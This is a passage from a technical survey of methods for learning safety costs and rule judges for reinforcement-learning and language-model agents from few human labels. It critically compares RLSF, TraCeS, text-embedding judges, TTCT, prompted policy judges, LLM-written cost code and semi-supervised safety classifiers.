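| Car Circle (same, with a car) | 500 steps | 1,063 | 9.4 / 14.3 | 0.5% / 0.8% of steps |
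| Point Goal (avoid obstacles) | 1 step | 7,892 | 24.7 / 26.2 | cost 35.1 / 34.2, limit 40 |
| Car Goal (same, with a car) | 1 step | 3,867 | 24.3 / 27.4 | cost 41.3 / 41.7, limit 40 |

On seven of the eleven benchmarks, including the first three in the table, one verdict per run was enough to train a fairly safe agent. The loss of reward in the Circle tasks fits the theory, since overestimating the cost makes an agent stay further from the boundary than it needs to.

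The results are less encouraging for the obstacle tasks, where the robot touches small obstacles only briefly. With verdicts on longer segments, the cost model heavily overestimated costs and performance dropped. The good results for these tasks come from labelling every step. In Point Goal, that means 7.9 million verdicts (7,892 runs of 1,000 steps), which would take a person about 2,200 hours at one verdict per second.

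Many rules for language-model agents resemble the obstacles more than the speed limit, because a single step, such as deleting a file or sending a message, can break them. But these agents' runs are usually much shorter than 1,000 steps, which makes it easier to isolate the step that broke the rule. RLSF has no results for such agents, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

### TraCeS: the chance that nothing has gone wrong yet

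*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) uses a slightly different label, which records whether the run has broken the rule by a given point. The annotator can give this label at the end of the run or at several checkpoints along the way. The rule may allow some bad behaviour, such as a few seconds outside a lane. *TraCeS* doesn't need to be given the limit on that behaviour or how much each step counts towards it, whereas RLSF does need to be given the limit.

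The model, which Low and colleagues call a violation estimator, gives each step a factor between 0 and 1. Multiplying the factors up to a given step yields the estimated probability that the run has not yet broken the rule. Suppose the factors for three steps are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.30. The probability falls from 0.98 to 0.93 and then to 0.28:

$$0.98\times0.95\times0.30\approx0.28$$

Low and colleagues take the negative logarithms of the factors to get costs that an agent can learn from. These costs are 0.02, 0.05 and 1.20, so most of the blame falls on the third step.

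RLSF multiplies probabilities too, but its estimate for a step depends only on the current state and action. The TraCeS estimator is a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the run forward from step to step. It can therefore learn to give "add a cake" a factor near 1 the first time and near 0 the second. For the $200 rule, the factor should drop sharply at step 11, with the plates. In four example tasks, the estimated cost tended to peak close to when the run exceeded its limit.

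The estimator trains directly on the product, without RLSF's surrogate. To keep training stable, Low and colleagues add the factors' logarithms instead of multiplying small numbers, and they keep each logarithm at or above −7. Checkpoints also help by narrowing down where the violation happened.

One verdict at the end of one run can't determine each step's factor, because 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.98 gives the same product as before. The estimator needs other runs to tell the steps apart. If a step also occurs in runs that people accepted, its factor must stay near 1, or the product for those runs would be too low. The estimator can therefore learn from the four lemonade runs that opening the drinks page is harmless, which RLSF's majority vote gets wrong. More than one set of factors may still fit the verdicts, and Low and colleagues present the factors as a useful training signal, not as the true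 costs.

The agent must produce runs that people would accept at least 90% of the time. Standard algorithms can't handle an average of products, so Low and colleagues use a stricter target, which requires the summed cost per run to average at most $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. Suppose nine runs each have a probability of 1 of being accepted and the tenth has a probability of 0.01. The average is 0.901, which meets the original target. But the tenth run has a cost of 4.6, so the average cost is 0.46, more than four times the limit. If the estimator is accurate, an agent that meets the stricter target is more careful than it has to be.

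### Results on twelve tasks

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on twelve simulated tasks in which robots run under a speed limit, circle inside a boundary or run down an avenue. The simulator again supplied the labels, marking a run as a violation once its total cost exceeded 25.

Agents trained with TraCeS had a mean cost below 25 on all twelve tasks. A simpler method that also knew neither the costs nor the limit achieved this on five. RLSF, which knew the limit, stayed below 25 on seven of the eight tasks that its code supports. TraCeS earned more reward than RLSF on six of those eight, and less on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The comparison may understate how well RLSF can perform, because Low and colleagues report giving it the same kind of labels as TraCeS. These labels mark a stretch as unsafe once the total cost passes 25, while RLSF's loss assumes that one unsafe step is enough to make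 a stretch unsafe.

A mean below 25 also doesn't guarantee that 90% of runs are acceptable. On the BallRun task the mean was 24.7, so many runs could have been above the limit.

The number of labelled runs also understates the number of verdicts used. The main experiments used between 2,627 and 8,832 labelled runs per task, but each run had a verdict every 20 steps, or every 5 in the shorter tasks. A 1,000-step run therefore had 50 verdicts. Since Low and colleagues assume that a violation can't be undone, a person could provide all 50 by marking the first checkpoint at which the rule was broken. That is much less work than making 50 separate decisions, but the person still has to find when the violation happened, which whole-run verdicts were supposed to make unnecessary.

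The counts also leave out the labelled data that Low and colleagues used to train the estimator before the agent started learning. On the four tasks they tried without this pretraining, performance was weaker, but the mean cost stayed below 25. With 1,000 newly labelled runs per task, the method still kept the mean cost below 25 on all twelve tasks, but with some loss of reward, which was largest on Walker2d (1,657 instead of 2,211).

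TraCeS had mixed results when it learned from a single verdict at the end of each run. After 5,000 labelled runs, the mean cost was 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on CarRun, but 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah. The evidence for TraCeS is considerably stronger with checkpoint labels than with one verdict per run.

### Wrong labels and a human annotator

Low and colleagues flipped a share of the labels at random to imitate annotators' mistakes, using 1,000 labelled runs per task. The table shows the resulting agents' mean cost, and the cost limit is again 25.

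| Labels flipped | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| 5% | 15.9 | 33.9 | 21.0 | 17.8 |
| 10% | 24.4 | 27.3 | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| 20% | 17.2 | 49.0 | 25.8 | 27.4 |

The paper concludes that the cost stays near or below the limit with up to 10% of labels flipped. That is fair for three of the tasks, but on Hopper the cost exceeds the limit at every noise level. Reward also fell, from 494 to 310 on AntRun when 20% of labels were flipped.

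Error rates of this size are realistic. The annotators for *ForesightSafety-SAGE* disagreed on 20% of trajectories, the rate expected if two people were each independently wrong about 11% of the time. Human mistakes are probably also harder to learn from than random flips. A random flip at one checkpoint leaves correct labels on either side, but a person who overlooks a violation will mislabel every later checkpoint in the run, and may overlook the same kind of violation in the next run.

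Low and colleagues also ran a small study with a human annotator. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, had to stay upright for 150 steps, and the annotator marked whether it fell. They trained each method three times with different random seeds, using 100 labelled runs per seed. The agent's only reward came from these verdicts. The annotator then watched ten new runs per seed without knowing which method had produced them.

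The agents trained with TraCeS stayed upright in 20 of 30 runs (66.7%), against 15 (50.0%) for RLSF and 10 (33.3%) for the simpler method. This is the only result here in which either method trained an agent using a person's verdicts, and it is encouraging that 100 labels had any effect. But the lead over RLSF is only five runs and could easily be chance. A fall is also far easier to see than a breach of a procurement policy.

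### Violations that a later step repairs

TraCeS assumes that a violation is permanent. Because no factor can exceed 1, the estimated probability that no violation has occurred can never rise. This assumption suits violations such as a robot crashing or an agent sending a confidential file to a stranger.

Now suppose the shopping agent adds a second cake at step 9, removes it at step 10 and pays at step 12. If the rule forbids *buying* two cakes, the run is safe throughout, because only one cake is in the basket when the agent pays. If the rule forbids ever having two cakes in the basket, the run is a violation from step 9 onwards, even after the agent removes the second cake. The assumption holds under either reading, provided that annotators apply the same one consistently.

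TraCeS fails if annotators mix the two readings of the rule. An annotator might mark the run as a violation at step 9, because there are two cakes in the basket, and as safe at step 12, because the agent paid for only one. TraCeS can't fit both labels because its estimated probability that the run is safe can't rise between those steps. Its loss is therefore lowest when the probability is 0.5 at both. The estimator then learns that the run is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, although neither reading supports this.

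Some rules apply only to the final state. For example, a coding agent may have to leave a project with all its tests passing. If it breaks a test at step 5 and fixes it at step 9, people would accept the result. Checkpoint labels would go from safe to unsafe and back, so annotators should judge only the finished run. TraCeS had its weakest results in that setting. The blame it assigns to each step is also less useful for these rules. If agents usually fix the tests they break, the factor for breaking a test has to stay high, and the drop comes only near the end of runs in which the test stays broken.

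RLSF handles the cake example if the state includes the basket and people judge only whole runs. Paying for two cakes occurs only in unsafe runs, so RLSF always labels it unsafe, with a cost of 1. Having two cakes in the basket occurs in both safe and unsafe runs, so its label depends on which kind is more common. If agents usually take the second cake out again, RLSF treats having two cakes in the basket as safe. If they usually pay for both, RLSF penalises them before they have bought anything.

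### One set of labels, one rule

Neither method takes the written constraint as input. The RLSF cost model receives a state and an action, and the TraCeS estimator receives these plus its summary of the run so far. Each model learns a single rule, and only from the annotator's verdicts. It can judge runs under that rule, but it can't be given a new one in writing. For the shopping agent's three rules, people would have to label runs for each rule separately, or give a combined verdict that wouldn't identify the step at fault or the rule it broke.

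Low and colleagues also tested a limit of 50 instead of 25. The mean cost stayed below the new limit on all four tasks, though only just on CarRun, at 49.9. But they used 5,000 runs per task with labels that reflected the new limit. The method works for either limit, but the estimator can only learn a changed limit from new labels.

Changing the agent is easier. Chirra and colleagues used cost functions learned with Point, a simple robot, to train Doggo, a robot that is harder to control, without new labels. To make this possible, they had left measurements of the robot's own body out of the cost model's input. In the Circle task, Doggo violated the constraint in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when it trained on the true costs, but its reward was also lower, at 2.00 compared with 2.69. Labels collected from one shopping agent might similarly help train another under the same rule.

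## Reusing labels across constraints through their wording

A judge that takes the text of the constraint as input can share labels between rules, unlike RLSF and TraCeS. Suppose people have labelled shopping runs under "buy no wine" and the shop's owner adds "buy no beer". The judge has already learned to distinguish buying an item from viewing it in the record. It only has to connect the word "beer" with the lagers and stouts in the basket, which a language model can do from its general training. A separate classifier for beer would have to learn all of this from new labels.

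How much existing labels help with a new constraint depends on how new it is. "Please keep wine out of the order" is an old rule in new words. "Buy no beer" puts a new object into a familiar form. "Buy no beer unless the order includes food" has a new form, and labels from simple bans may not help much with the condition. Papers tend to call success at any of these "generalisation", so readers need to check which one a test covers.

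The labels also have to train the judge to use the rule's wording. If people only label runs under the wine rule, a judge can get every answer right by flagging wine and ignoring the wording. It will then still flag wine when the rule is about beer. To prevent this, people can label the same run under several rules that give different verdicts. The extra verdicts take fairly little effort once someone has read the run.

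### Comparing the rule with a description of the moment

Lou and colleagues built a judge that needs no labelled runs at all. It works in four steps:

1. A language model (OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo) condenses the constraint, which may be long-winded or vague, into a short statement of what it forbids.
2. A second, much smaller model turns this statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that point in similar directions.
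3. A program describes the agent's current situation in words, using templates, and the small model embeds this description too.
4. The judge computes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the similarity exceeds a threshold $T$, the step gets a cost of 1:

$$\hat c_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \cos(h_c,h_{o_t})>T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

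Here $h_c$ is the embedding of the constraint and $h_{o_t}$ is the embedding of the description at step $t$. A prohibition names the thing to avoid, so a description of a step that violates it should resemble it. For example, "the agent buys a bottle of red wine" is closer in meaning to "buying alcohol" than "the agent buys a set of plates" is.

The small model needs some adjustment, because in ordinary language "avoid the lava" and "avoid the water" are quite similar sentences. Lou and colleagues trained it on pairs of constraints. Each pair has a label $Y$, which is 1 if both constraints forbid the same thing and 0 if they don't, and training minimises

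$$\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac12\big(Y^i-\cos(h^i_1,h^i_2)\big)^2$$

On one layout of the HazardWorld grid, ten rounds of training with 128 pairs each raised recall from 86.6% to 98.0% and precision from 87.4% to 89.8%. The task had only 20 constraints, each forbidding lava, water or grass, so sorting them by hazard implicitly labels every possible pair. That takes a few minutes, compared with weeks for labelling runs.

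Condensing the constraints also helped. In a level where lava covers everything except one winding path, agents broke the constraint 3.2 times per run with condensed constraints and 6.8 times with the original sentences. Lou and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 the constraint and the description and asked directly for a verdict. Both did worse than the embedding method, but they are now several generations old, so the comparison is a poor guide to what prompting can do today.

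Most of the remaining human work is in writing the templates. A program that writes "the agent is standing on lava" must first detect lava, which is easy in a simulator and hard with a camera. Engineers write the templates once per environment rather than once per rule, which reduces the work. But if the templates never mention an item's price, the judge can't apply a spending limit, even if it interprets the rule correctly. Someone also has to choose the threshold, which was 0.4 in the grid and 0.55 in the robot tasks. A developer with a new environment would need at least some labelled steps to find a good value.

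Lou and colleagues criticise earlier methods for failing on new constraints, but they report no results for constraints held out of fine-tuning. Their results show that the judge handles varied wordings of a few bans. They don't show how it would do on a new ban, such as "keep off the ice".

### Where similarity fails

The formula implies that rules requiring an action, such as "always ask the customer before paying", will cause trouble. The step in which the agent asks the customer closely resembles the rule, so the judge is likely to flag it, while a payment without asking may pass. The condensing model could turn the rule into a prohibition, "paying without asking", but the description of the bad step would then have to mention that the agent didn't ask, and templates normally describe what the agent did.

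Exceptions cause a similar problem. The rule "buy no alcohol except cooking wine" allows cooking wine and forbids beer, but a description of buying cooking wine shares more words and meaning with the rule than a description of buying beer does. The word "except" reverses the verdict without changing the topic much, and embeddings mainly capture topic.

The judge fails on rules about quantity or order because it evaluates one step at a time. "The agent adds a cake to the basket" is equally similar to "at most one cake" at step 4 and at step 9. A template could produce "the agent adds a second cake", but the program that fills it in would then have to count the cakes, and its programmer would have to know in advance that cakes matter.

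### Comparing the rule with the whole run

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, addressed this by embedding the run. Their judge, TTCT, handles rules such as "don't touch lava more than three times" and "don't drive after you drink wine". One network reads the constraint, and a second reads the run step by step, producing an embedding at each step that summarises the run so far. The embedding after the second cake can therefore differ from the one after the first.

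TTCT learns by matching runs with the constraints they violate. Suppose a training batch contains three shopping runs and three rules:

| | No alcohol | At most one cake | At most $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, total $80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two cakes, total $60 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wine and furniture, total $250 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ between run $i$ and rule $j$ for every cell. It then turns each row into probabilities,

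$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

and training moves these towards a target that favours the cells marked 1. The columns get the same treatment. CLIP, a well-known model that matches pictures with captions, learns in much the same way, except that a picture has one correct caption while a run can break several rules.

This makes good use of each run, because the judge also learns from the safe cells. However, people or a program must fill in the whole table. Dong and colleagues trained on batches of 194 pairs, which makes a table of 37,636 cells. A program can easily fill in that many, but people could not.

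A second loss teaches the judge *when* a rule is broken. Dong and colleagues cut each run off at step $T$, where the agent first violates the constraint. They then compare the similarities $s_t$ at different steps of the same run:

$$p_t=\frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}e^{s_k}},\qquad \mathcal L_{WT}=-\frac1T\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log(1-p_t)+\log p_T\Big]$$

The loss is low if the similarity stays low up to step $T-1$ and jumps at step $T$. For the cake rule, the run ends at step 9. The similarity should still be low at step 4, which teaches the judge that one cake doesn't violate "at most one cake". Every training pair must therefore include the exact step of the first violation, which is more detail than the whole-run verdict that RLSF or TraCeS can learn from.

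### Who labelled the pairs

Dong and colleagues present TTCT as a replacement for manually designed cost functions. According to their appendix, they created the pairs by collecting many runs of an agent acting at random in the simulator, then writing a program, the descriptor, that analysed each run and produced sentences about it from templates. This gave them more than 200 constraints, some of which require arithmetic, such as a budget of 20 health points from which grass takes 3 and lava takes 2.

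The labels came from the descriptor, a program with access to the simulator, so no person labelled a run. To pair a run with "do not cross lava more than five times", the descriptor has to detect lava and count the crossings, which is most of what a cost function does. Dong and colleagues also wrote a checking function by hand for every constraint. They used these functions for the comparison agents and to measure violations, but the agents trained with TTCT never received their output.

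The method is therefore best seen as a way to turn simulator knowledge into a judge that accepts sentences, like the constraint interpreter of Yang and colleagues. For a real web shop, people or another model would have to supply the pairs and identify the step where each violation occurs.

On the test pairs, TTCT had a recall of 98.2%, a precision of 80.8% and an accuracy of about 98%. These figures imply that roughly 8% of the test pairs were violations. If only 1% were, and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, precision would drop to about a third. The test also provides little evidence about new rules. Dong and colleagues split the *pairs* at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so a sentence in the test set would usually also have appeared in training, paired with other runs.

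### A learned cost that did better than the true one

TTCT also gives small costs to steps before a violation. From the text of the constraint alone, it predicts a total between 0 and 1, and it learns to split this total over the steps that come before the violation by minimising

$$\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat c_t-\hat C(y)\Big)^2$$

Here $\hat C(y)$ is the predicted total for constraint $y$, and $\hat c_t$ is the cost of step $t$. The cost becomes 1 once the similarity between the run and the constraint reaches a threshold.

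This loss is odd because both sides of the subtraction are the model's own predictions, so costs close to zero for every step and every rule would also satisfy it. The split is still sensible in the examples that Dong and colleagues show. Under a limit of eight lava touches, the cost peaks at the eighth, and in the health-point puzzle, the more damaging terrain gets the higher cost.

The next table shows how often trained agents violated their constraint, for three standard training algorithms and two tasks. Agents that did not take the constraints into account violated them in 88% of runs in the grid task and 32% in the robot task.

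| Task and algorithm | True cost | TTCT | TTCT without the early costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 28% | 56% |
| Grid, CPPO-PID | 40% | 28% | 52% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% | 48% | 43% |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 19% | 35% |
| Robot, CPPO-PID | 35% | 11% | 29% |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41% | 10% | 23% |

TTCT beat the true cost in all six cases, with about the same reward or more. Although it imitates the true cost imperfectly, it did better because it warns the agent earlier. In these experiments, the true cost stayed at 0 until the agent broke the rule, then became 1 as the run ended. An agent that had touched lava four times under a limit of five therefore got no warning from the true cost. TTCT assigns some cost before the rule is broken, and without these early costs it beat the true cost in only four of the six cases.

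This comparison somewhat favours TTCT. An engineer writing a cost function by hand could also add a small penalty for every touch of lava, and Dong and colleagues did not compare against such a function. A violation rate of 28% would also be far too high for most uses.

Dong and colleagues then tested whether TTCT transfers without further training. They used the judge from the grid in LavaWall, a task with the same goal in which a wall of lava with one opening crosses the room. Agents trained there with TTCT violated their constraints about as rarely as agents trained with the true cost. This result is evidence of transfer to a new environment, but the experiment didn't test new sentences, which an owner who adds a rule would care about.

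### Judges that read a rule for the first time

A more direct method is to put the rule and the record into a large language model's prompt and ask for a verdict. Some developers train models specifically for this. *DynaGuard* (2025) introduced a small judge for rules that users write themselves, along with DynaBench, a dataset for training and testing it. The judge explains which rule was broken and why. *DynaGuard* claims state-of-the-art results, but also says the model will probably need updates as new uses emerge, which suggests that it can't handle every new rule.

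OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, also from 2025, reasons about a written policy before it gives a verdict. *CourtGuard* (2026) used the 20-billion-parameter version, with the full policy in the developer's part of the prompt and the text to judge in the user's part. Changing the policy means editing the prompt, with no new labels or training.

Such a judge can only be as good as the rule it receives. *PolicyGuard* (2026) measured this for a filter that stops confidential material from reaching coding agents. The same model judged the same 927 prompts under different versions of the policy:

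| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full policy in ordinary language | 96.8% |
| The same content as a structured rubric | 90.7% |
| One line | 64.6% |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 61.4% |

The one-line rule was hardly better than irrelevant text. A shop owner who writes "no alcohol" should therefore expect the judge to guess about liqueur chocolates, and should write down whether they are allowed. This moves human effort from labelling to writing, but the writer will usually want some labelled examples to find where the policy is unclear, and those belong in the label budget. The filter made no mistakes on 217 prompts that the policy's author never saw, so the good result doesn't seem to come from fitting the policy to the test. However, these were single prompts, so they are weak evidence about rules that depend on a whole run.

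Implied harm is harder to detect. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard on instructions for a robot, such as turning on the stove to teach a cat not to sit there, and the model missed much of the implied harm. The policies it received mirrored general categories from chat safety, which may explain some of the misses.

In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract rules from safety documents. The model merges duplicate rules, predicts the outcome of each action a computer-using agent proposes, and lists the rules the action would break. They report a safety rate above 97.6% on two benchmarks. This rate describes how agents behave with the judge in place. It doesn't measure how accurate the verdicts are, because an overcautious judge could also achieve it.

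Better tests of unseen rules exist for images. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that judges such as Meta's Llama Guard are trained and tested on the same fixed list of harms, so the tests don't measure how they would handle a changed list. It proposes training under one policy and testing under others. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) keeps some rule definitions out of training. It also checks whether a model's verdict changes when only the rule changes, a test that a judge fails if it ignores the rule.

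*AdaGuard* (2026) applies the same idea when training a judge for agents. Some examples change only the rule, and others only the behaviour. The judge also has to name every rule the agent broke, which makes it harder to reach the correct verdict by chance.

### Turning the rule into code

A language model can also read the rule once and write a program that computes the cost. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this for simulated robots in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. Their method, PROCO, is for when nearly all recorded data are safe, for example because an operator stopped the robot before every collision. The language model receives a description of the constraint and of each number in the robot's observations, then writes a Python function that returns a cost of 0 or 1.

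Code can easily check the rules that similarity fails on. It can count the cakes, compare a sum with the $200 limit, and express "unless" as an if-statement. A person can also read the program to see which interpretation of the rule it implements.

The programs still contain mistakes, so PROCO checks them against data. A function must first flag every sample in a set of up to 100 labelled unsafe ones. It must then flag between 10% and 30% of the safe samples, because Xue and colleagues want it to flag states close to danger so that the agent learns to turn back in time. If a function fails either check, the language model gets the result as feedback and tries again, up to ten times.

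In one task, a robot has to stay at least 0.3 metres from hazards. The first function used almost exactly that distance and flagged 2% of the safe samples. After feedback, the model doubled the distance to 0.6 metres, which flagged 40%. The third version used 0.45 metres.

In another task, a walking robot must not exceed a speed of 2.3415. The first function already had a margin of 5%, yet it caught only 98 of the 100 unsafe samples, because the observation contains the speed at the end of each step and the robot may have been faster during the step. The model widened the margin to 10%, which caught 99, and then to 15%. The constraint was clearly worded, and careful reading would not have revealed this problem with the measurements, so the labelled violations were needed to find it.

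A PROCO function would be a poor judge for auditing because it is designed to err on the side of flagging. If 5% of samples are violations and the function flags all of them along with 20% of safe samples, only about one flag in five is correct.

Code is also limited to quantities that appear in the observations or can be derived from them, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge. They could not apply PROCO to camera-based robot tasks because models can't yet write accurate enough cost functions for images. Many rules for language-model agents have the same problem. A program can check a total or a file path, but "don't reveal confidential plans" has no variable to compare with a threshold. The program could pass the text to a language model, but that would be a prompted judge again.

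### What a few labels on the new rule add

The most direct way to measure the value of labels on a new constraint would be to give the judge 0, 10 and 100 of them and compare its accuracy on fresh runs. Lou and colleagues and Dong and colleagues report nothing of the kind. Xue and colleagues come closest, though they measure how safely agents behave and not how often the function is right. They varied the number of feedback rounds over 17 tasks:

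| Maximum feedback rounds | Average cost | Average reward | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45 | 0.15 | 8 of 17 |
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.16 | 8 of 17 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 11 of 17 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 15 of 17 |

A task counts as safe if the cost is at most 1, which corresponds to ten unsafe steps per run. With no feedback, the language model works from the description alone. With ten rounds of feedback, the cost falls by more than half and the reward hardly changes. Results for single tasks are noisy. In one task, the cost rose from 1.19 with no feedback to 3.77 with five rounds, then fell to 0.04 with ten.

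The labelled violations account for only part of the improvement, since the feedback also uses the safe data. In the hazards example, all the feedback came from the safe samples. The walking robot task is more informative because its published feedback came entirely from the 100 labelled violations. The cost in that task fell from 2.09 without feedback to 0.58 with up to ten rounds. This result comes from one task with three training runs, but the size of the effect is plausible because the labels corrected a specific error that could not be found from the description.

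One hundred labels may also take less work to collect than it sounds, because each covers a single moment and a robot that speeds for ten seconds provides many at once. But a hundred moments from the same run would mostly repeat the same mistake, so people need violations from different runs to find different ways of breaking a rule.

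## Learning from unlabelled trajectories

Labelled violations from different runs are scarce, but unlabelled runs are plentiful because an agent produces one each time it works. *Semi-supervised learning* trains a model on a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one. In the most common version, the judge labels the unlabelled runs and then trains on those labels. This is partly circular, but it can work because a judge that detects the obvious violations can use them to learn what less obvious ones look like.

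### Pseudo-labels and altered copies

*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) combines two older ideas to train image classifiers. The first is the *pseudo-label*, a label that the model being trained gives to an unlabelled example and then learns from. *FixMatch* keeps a pseudo-label only if the model's confidence in it reaches a threshold. The second idea is *consistency training*, which trains the model to give an example the same label before and after a change that doesn't affect the right answer, such as shifting a photo of a dog by a few pixels.

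FixMatch makes two copies of each unlabelled image. The model gets its pseudo-label from a lightly altered copy, then trains on a heavily altered one. The full loss is

$$\mathcal L=\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}H\big(y_b,p(\alpha(x_b))\big)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B}\mathbf 1\big(\max q_b\ge\tau\big)\,H\big(\hat q_b,p(\mathcal A(u_b))\big)$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss on $B$ labelled examples $x_b$ with labels $y_b$. The second covers $\mu B$ unlabelled examples $u_b$. The light alteration is $\alpha$, the heavy one is $\mathcal A$, and $p$ gives the model's probability for each class. The model's class probabilities for the lightly altered copy are $q_b=p(\alpha(u_b))$, and $\hat q_b$ is the most likely class. The factor $\mathbf 1(\cdot)$ is 1 if the top probability reaches the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. For a definite label, the cross-entropy $H$ is minus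 the logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. Sohn and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.95 and the weight $\lambda$ to 1, and used seven unlabelled examples for each labelled one.

Suppose a judge for the alcohol rule receives an unlabelled run in which the shopping agent buys Rioja. The light copy changes only the format of the timestamps, and the judge gives "violation" a probability of 0.97. This is above the threshold of 0.95, so "violation" becomes the pseudo-label. For the heavy copy, a program removes the steps in which the agent only scrolls and rewords the rest. The judge gives "violation" a probability of 0.60 on this copy, so the loss is $-\log 0.60\approx0.51$, and training raises the probability. Training on the light copy instead would give a loss of only 0.03, so the judge would learn almost nothing. If the probability on the light copy had been 0.80, the run would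 have contributed nothing for now. More runs pass the threshold as the judge grows more confident during training.

The altered copies matter a great deal. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, FixMatch had an error rate of about 5%, compared with about 50% for plain pseudo-labelling. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the heavy alteration with a light one, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%, close to guessing.

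The choice of labelled examples also matters when there are few. With one label per class, median accuracy was 78% when the labelled photos were the most typical of their class and 10% when they were outliers. A judge might have the same difficulty if its only labelled alcohol violation were an unusual one, such as a box of liqueur chocolates.

### Alterations that change the verdict

Shifting a photo doesn't change what it shows, but many changes to a trajectory can affect whether it breaks a rule. Take the run in which the shopping agent adds a cake at step 4, wine at step 6 and a second cake at step 9. Suppose it also asks the customer for approval at step 3 and pays at step 12, and that a third rule requires it to ask before paying.

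| Alteration | No alcohol | At most one cake | Ask before paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Violation | Violation | Safe |
| Reword the steps, keeping items, numbers and order | Violation | Violation | Safe |
| Cut steps 1 to 5 | Violation | Safe | Violation |
| Cut steps 7 to 12 | Violation | Safe | Safe |
| Move the question to after the payment | Violation | Violation | Violation |

Cutting steps 1 to 5 removes the first cake, so the copy no longer violates the cake rule. Training the judge on that copy with the pseudo-label "violation" would teach it that one cake is too many. The same cut also removes the agent's question, so a safe run becomes a violation of the ordering rule.

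Rewording keeps all three verdicts only if it preserves the details. "The agent adds another cake" can easily become "the agent adds a cake", which loses the evidence of an earlier cake when the earlier step is missing or unclear. For counting and ordering rules, a program could safely remove steps that are irrelevant to the rule, but it would need a way to identify them.

Another option is to reword the constraint and leave the run unchanged. The judge should give the same verdict for "buy no alcohol" and "please keep alcoholic drinks out of the order". This avoids damaging the run, although a careless rewording of "at most one" can still change the rule.

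### Safety classifiers with 200 or 2,000 labels

In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025) tested these methods on single prompts to chatbots and on the chatbots' responses. They knew of no earlier study that had applied semi-supervised learning to this task. Their classifier, a language model with 180 million parameters, learned from 200 or 2,000 labelled examples and used the rest of the training data without labels. For comparison, they trained it on all the labels, about 77,000 for prompts and 34,000 for responses.

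Researchers compared FixMatch with two later variants, MarginMatch and MultiMatch. MarginMatch also checks whether a pseudo-label has stayed stable during training. MultiMatch adds thresholds that adapt to each class and combines the predictions of three classification heads, which are separate output layers on the same model.

Two ways of making the altered copies were tried: translating the text into another language and back, and asking a language model to rewrite it. The model had to find words that might suggest harm and replace them with others that kept the same intent. Back-translation sometimes changed the text too little or, when the other language was Russian, changed it completely.

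The table shows MultiMatch's results with rewritten copies. Each score is an F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall on the harmful class. The scores are averaged over three choices of labelled examples. An F1 of 1 is perfect, and the invented judge with 40% precision and 80% recall would score 0.53.

| Test set | 200 labels | 200 + unlabelled | 2,000 labels | 2,000 + unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
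| WildGuard prompts | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| OpenAI moderation prompts | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.659 | 0.585 |
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 0.642 | 0.672 | 0.769 | 0.776 |
| WildGuard responses | 0.586 | 0.607 | 0.689 | 0.704 |
| XSTest responses | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.641 | 0.672 |
| Aegis 2.0 responses | 0.566 | 0.538 | 0.632 | 0.683 |

With all labels, the classifier scored 0.870 on WildGuard prompts and 0.721 on WildGuard responses. With 200 labels, adding unlabelled data closed about two fifths of the gap to full supervision on prompts, and with 2,000 labels it closed about two thirds. This reduces the labelling needed, but 200 labels with unlabelled data still did worse than 2,000 labels alone. The classifier also needed far fewer than 77,000 labels even without unlabelled data. Dinută and colleagues found that performance levelled off at around 2,000 labels, with no significant improvement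 at 20,000.

The training data all came from WildGuard, and the results on other test sets are less reliable. With 2,000 labels, all six combinations of method and alteration did worse on OpenAI's moderation set than training on the labels alone. On XSTest, which contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, five of the six did worse, and the lowest scored 0.533, compared with 0.641 for the labels alone. Dinută and colleagues suggest that the unlabelled data were not varied enough, and that a larger model might generalise better. They report no spread across the three choices of labels, so the smallest differences in the table may be noise.

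A developer would also need labels to find out which of the six combinations helps on their own data. Dinută and colleagues set aside 8,557 labelled prompts for validation, more than four times as many as in the larger training set.

### The hidden cost of a balanced seed set

The *seed set* is the small labelled set from which semi-supervised training starts. Dinută and colleagues drew 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts for theirs. They could balance the set without extra labelling because their dataset already had labels.

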